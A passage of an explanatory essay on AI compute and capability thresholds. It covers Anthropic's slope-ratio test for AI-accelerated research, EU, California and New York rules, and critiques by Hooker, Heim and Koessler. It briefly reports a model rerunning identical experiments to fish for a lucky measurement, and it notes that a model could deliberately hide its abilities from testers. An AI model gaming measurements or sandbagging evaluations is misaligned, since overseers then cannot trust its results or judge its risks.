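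Anthropic turned instead to the trend in capabilities. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains, its researchers built their own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Anthropic version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. The researchers then measured acceleration in these steps:

1. They took the highest score that each Claude model achieved under any setting, and kept only the models that set a new record for the company.
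2. They plotted these scores against time and split the series at a chosen model.
3. They fitted one straight line to the earlier part and another to the later part.
4. They divided the later slope by the earlier one.

For example, if the scores rose by 10 points a year before the split and 18 points a year after it, the slope ratio would be 1.8. The researchers repeated the calculation with the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

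If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Epoch AI's researchers assume, a slope ratio of 2 corresponds roughly to the old thousandfold threshold. Steady growth of 35-fold a year then appears as a straight line, and growth of 35²-fold (1,225-fold) a year appears as a line twice as steep, because ln(35²) = 2 ln 35. The new method also accounts for post-training without a calendar rule, because benchmarks are run on the finished model.

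The slope comparison rests on little data. When the split is at the most recent earlier model, the later line passes through only two points. If those two models came out three months apart and differed by 4 points, the slope would be 16 points a year, and a one-point error in either score would change it to 12 or 20. The score for Mythos Preview was particularly uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. However, Anthropic found that the slopes stayed fairly stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models.

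Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to factors other than AI speeding up its research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The slope ratio can't support that attribution, because more staff, more chips or a good idea from a human researcher would steepen the line just as AI would. Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company also published examples of the model's poor judgment. In one, the model had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical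 code to try to get a lucky measurement. These examples make it believable that the model could not replace senior researchers, but they are weaker evidence that it wasn't speeding up their work. Anthropic accepted that outsiders would find it hard to examine the basis for its judgment.

### The July 2026 threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revised threshold among the policy's recent changes. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic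 would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

Effective compute now appears only in an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it about 81-fold. The calculation is the same as in 2024, but neither the 9-fold nor the 81-fold figure is a limit.

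In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic had assumed that AI could not be accelerating progress in capabilities if overall progress was not accelerating. But AI might speed up research enough to offset a slowdown from another cause, such as a shortage of chips. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the steady trend might continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. AI could therefore be responsible for much of the field's progress without meeting the acceleration test, as long as the overall rate had not doubled.

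## Ways to update a threshold

Before changing a threshold, legislators have to decide what it is for, because different aims require changes in opposite directions. If they want a rule to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, since developers need less compute each year to reach that ability. If they want it to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow.

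In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost. A regulator has to watch the largest training runs to catch new dangers, and smaller and smaller runs over time to track the spread of known ones.

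### Fixed, falling and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share between large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. In their median forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 45 at the end of 2025 to 77 at the end of 2026 and 165 at the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306). The median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP is 81 in 2028.

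EU law would not apply to all of these models, because developers release some only outside the EU. But the forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some that the law would cover.

As an alternative to a fixed threshold, Kumar and Manning examined a relative one, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of about 6 to 35. Their medians for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply about 48 new models in 2028 alone. The relative threshold suits a regulator with a limited staff because the number of new models it covers each year would stay fairly steady.

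A single company can move a relative threshold. If the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, a developer that raised the record from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP would also raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. The rule would no longer cover new models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, although they would be no less dangerous than similar models it had covered before. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

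The choice of rule makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose three rules all start at 10^26 FLOP, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, and the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year. The last column below gives the effective compute of the smallest model each rule covers, measured relative to the starting year's methods.

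| Rule | Threshold after three years | Effective compute of the smallest model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Falling | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Relative | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^29 |

Only a falling threshold keeps covering models as capable as those it first covered, but it also creates the most work. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 7 models had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. A threshold that fell from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028 would cover more than 165 models.

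Heim and Koessler call the rate of algorithmic progress an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A dangerous ability may become less so if defences improve or society adapts, and experience may show that regulators worried needlessly about some models. Better algorithms also bring start-ups and academics within reach of any given threshold, and lowering it would burden them further. Algorithmic progress can therefore be a reason to raise the threshold as well as to lower it.

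### A schedule for lowering the threshold

The simplest way to follow algorithmic progress is to divide the threshold by a fixed factor each year:

T(t) = T₀/g^t

The updated threshold is T₀ / g^t, where T₀ is the starting threshold, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability is assumed to fall each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at g = 3 and to about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP at g = 60.

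About 3,000 A100 chips running at half their peak speed would need three months to perform 3.7 × 10^24 operations. At the same speed, a single A100 could perform 4.6 × 10^20 in about five weeks. This comparison illustrates how uncertain g is and isn't a forecast. Nobody has shown that one chip will soon be enough to train a dangerous model. With Anson Ho's best guess of g = 10, the threshold after three years would be 10^23 FLOP, the figure the European Commission already uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

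The uncertainty compounds because g is raised to the power t. The two values of g differ by a factor of 20, so after three years the thresholds differ by a factor of 20^3, or 8,000. Legislators could limit the error by setting the schedule one year at a time and re-estimating g before each cut.

Even a perfectly accurate schedule would eventually stop working. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, considers an international agreement that bans training above a threshold and moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the threshold, and developers could also train dangerous models on groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, compute-based control would probably become infeasible. Training methods that link many small sites over the internet would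 make this happen sooner. Barnett expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research into better algorithms.

A reporting law such as California's depends less on finding hidden chips, because it is aimed at large companies that operate openly. But it would also become impractical if its threshold fell so far that thousands of small laboratories had to file reports.

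### Adjusting the threshold for each model

A schedule sets the same threshold for every developer, regardless of how efficient their methods are. One response to President Biden's 2023 order proposed an efficiency-adjusted reporting threshold instead. Regulators would choose a capability level that concerned them and estimate how much compute a baseline method needed to reach it, for example 10^26 FLOP. A developer using the baseline method would have to report any run above that figure. A developer with better methods would also have to report a run that reached the same capability level with less compute.

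Critics of the idea replied that complicated rules are harder to enforce. They also argued that a rule that only determines who must report need not follow a fixed capability, as long as it covers the most powerful models at any given time. Another difficulty is that a developer with better methods can't be sure its model has reached the chosen level until it tests the model, so for that developer the rule is really a capability threshold expressed in FLOP.

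Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now. A model's effective compute figure is hard to check from outside, and they warn that a developer could keep it low by deliberately making the model do badly on benchmarks. Basing the figure on loss would make this harder, but loss is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. Publishing the figure could also reveal to competitors how far the developer's methods had advanced.

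They do consider the measure promising, and suggest it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if there were an agreed basket of benchmarks. Until then, they think it is best used inside companies, which have the necessary data. They cite Anthropic's testing intervals as an example.

### Who may change the number

The European Commission has the strongest power to update its threshold of any authority with one in force. Article 51 of the AI Act directs it to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period. The threshold had not changed by December 2026.

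The Act doesn't make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for change, which suggests lowering it. But it also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold would have to rise as those models advance. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising it to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The Act's other stated reason, increased hardware efficiency, affects how many developers can afford to train a model above the threshold but not how dangerous a model at the threshold is.

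The Commission can designate individual models, so it can cover an unusually capable one below 10^25 FLOP without changing the rule for other models. It can consider the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. However, the Commission first has to learn that the model deserves attention.

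Changing California's threshold requires an act of the legislature. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour raw compute over effective compute.

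New York's RAISE Act likewise sets its threshold in the statute, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and report annually. The March 2026 amendments left the threshold unchanged.

Biden's order gave the US Secretary of Commerce a more flexible power to define the covered models and update the definition regularly. Heim and Koessler suggested a check at least every couple of months. An agency can react faster than a legislature, but this power ended with the order.

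### The case against compute thresholds

Updating the number would not satisfy those who think compute is the wrong thing to count. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for any fixed number. Hooker cites small models that outperform much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

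Comparing the two models by parameter count exaggerates the gap in compute. Falcon had over 20 times as many parameters as Llama 3, but it was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Llama 3 used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, or about 5 times as much. That gap is still wide enough for a threshold to cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one.

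Hooker's objection about inference-time compute, the compute a model uses when it runs after training, is harder to answer. A user can have the model reason step by step at length, or generate many answers and keep the best. Hooker cites estimates that some of these techniques improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, but its training compute would stay the same.

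Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, to allow for gains from improvements made after pretraining. They did not expect these improvements to raise a model's capabilities as much as several generations of growth in compute would. They wrote this before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A tenfold margin also covers only part of the range of gains that Hooker cites.

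A falling threshold can also miss distilled models. If a developer trained a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and could distil most of its ability into a smaller model for 3% of that amount, as with DistilBERT, the smaller model would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. The threshold would eventually fall far enough to cover the smaller model, but that model could appear within months of its parent.

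Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a dynamic threshold that selects the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. The index could combine compute with tests for specific dangers such as biological weapons. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises with incomes. The comparison is imperfect because the number of models in the top 5% depends on how many models the regulator counts. If developers released hundreds of trivial models, more of the serious ones would fall within the top 5%. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be selected.

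### Using compute to decide what to test

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism misunderstands what compute thresholds are for. In their two-stage scheme, compute only determines which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results then help determine what safeguards a model needs. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and the regulator can then lift any precautionary restrictions.

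The two-stage scheme deals well with models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, but it can miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. It therefore works best with a low threshold, a power to designate individual models, or both. A low threshold is tolerable only if the duties it triggers are light.

Regulators can't skip the first stage and test every model, because thorough testing takes a great deal of work. Standard benchmarks are fairly easy to run, but looking for dangerous abilities often requires experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity to question a model at length. Small changes in wording can alter the results. A model may also have an ability that doesn't show up in tests, either because the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out or because the developer, or the model itself, hid it deliberately. Testers also have to decide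 how much inference-time compute to let the model use on each task.

Tests also come late. A developer can test partly trained versions of a model, but forecasts made before training are unreliable. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model already exists and someone may steal or copy it. Barnett points out that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A compute threshold can at least alert the regulator before the run starts.

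### Proposals from Anthropic's chief executive

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), proposed a two-stage scheme for US law. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

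The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, would apply to companies that develop models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The financial test allows this lower threshold without burdening start-ups, but it also exempts a small company that distils a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

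According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, US Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its capability and has no fixed compute threshold. The bill would give the federal government access to such models for testing, but developers would not need government approval to release them.

By November, Amodei too was relying more on capability triggers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. In September, Amodei had suggested slowing progress by either limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking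 models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers capability thresholds administered by a qualified agency, because they reward developers for making models safer.

The speed limit would also depend on capability. Parekh reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei as applying Anthropic's wait to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström, a critic of the company's plans, considers 14 days hopelessly short. The trigger is also open to interpretation, since the quoted commitment doesn't specify a score or margin that would count as an advance.

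Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs as well as releases. An agency deciding whether to let a run begin would have no finished model to test, so it would have to rely on the developer's forecasts, results from earlier models and the planned amount of compute.
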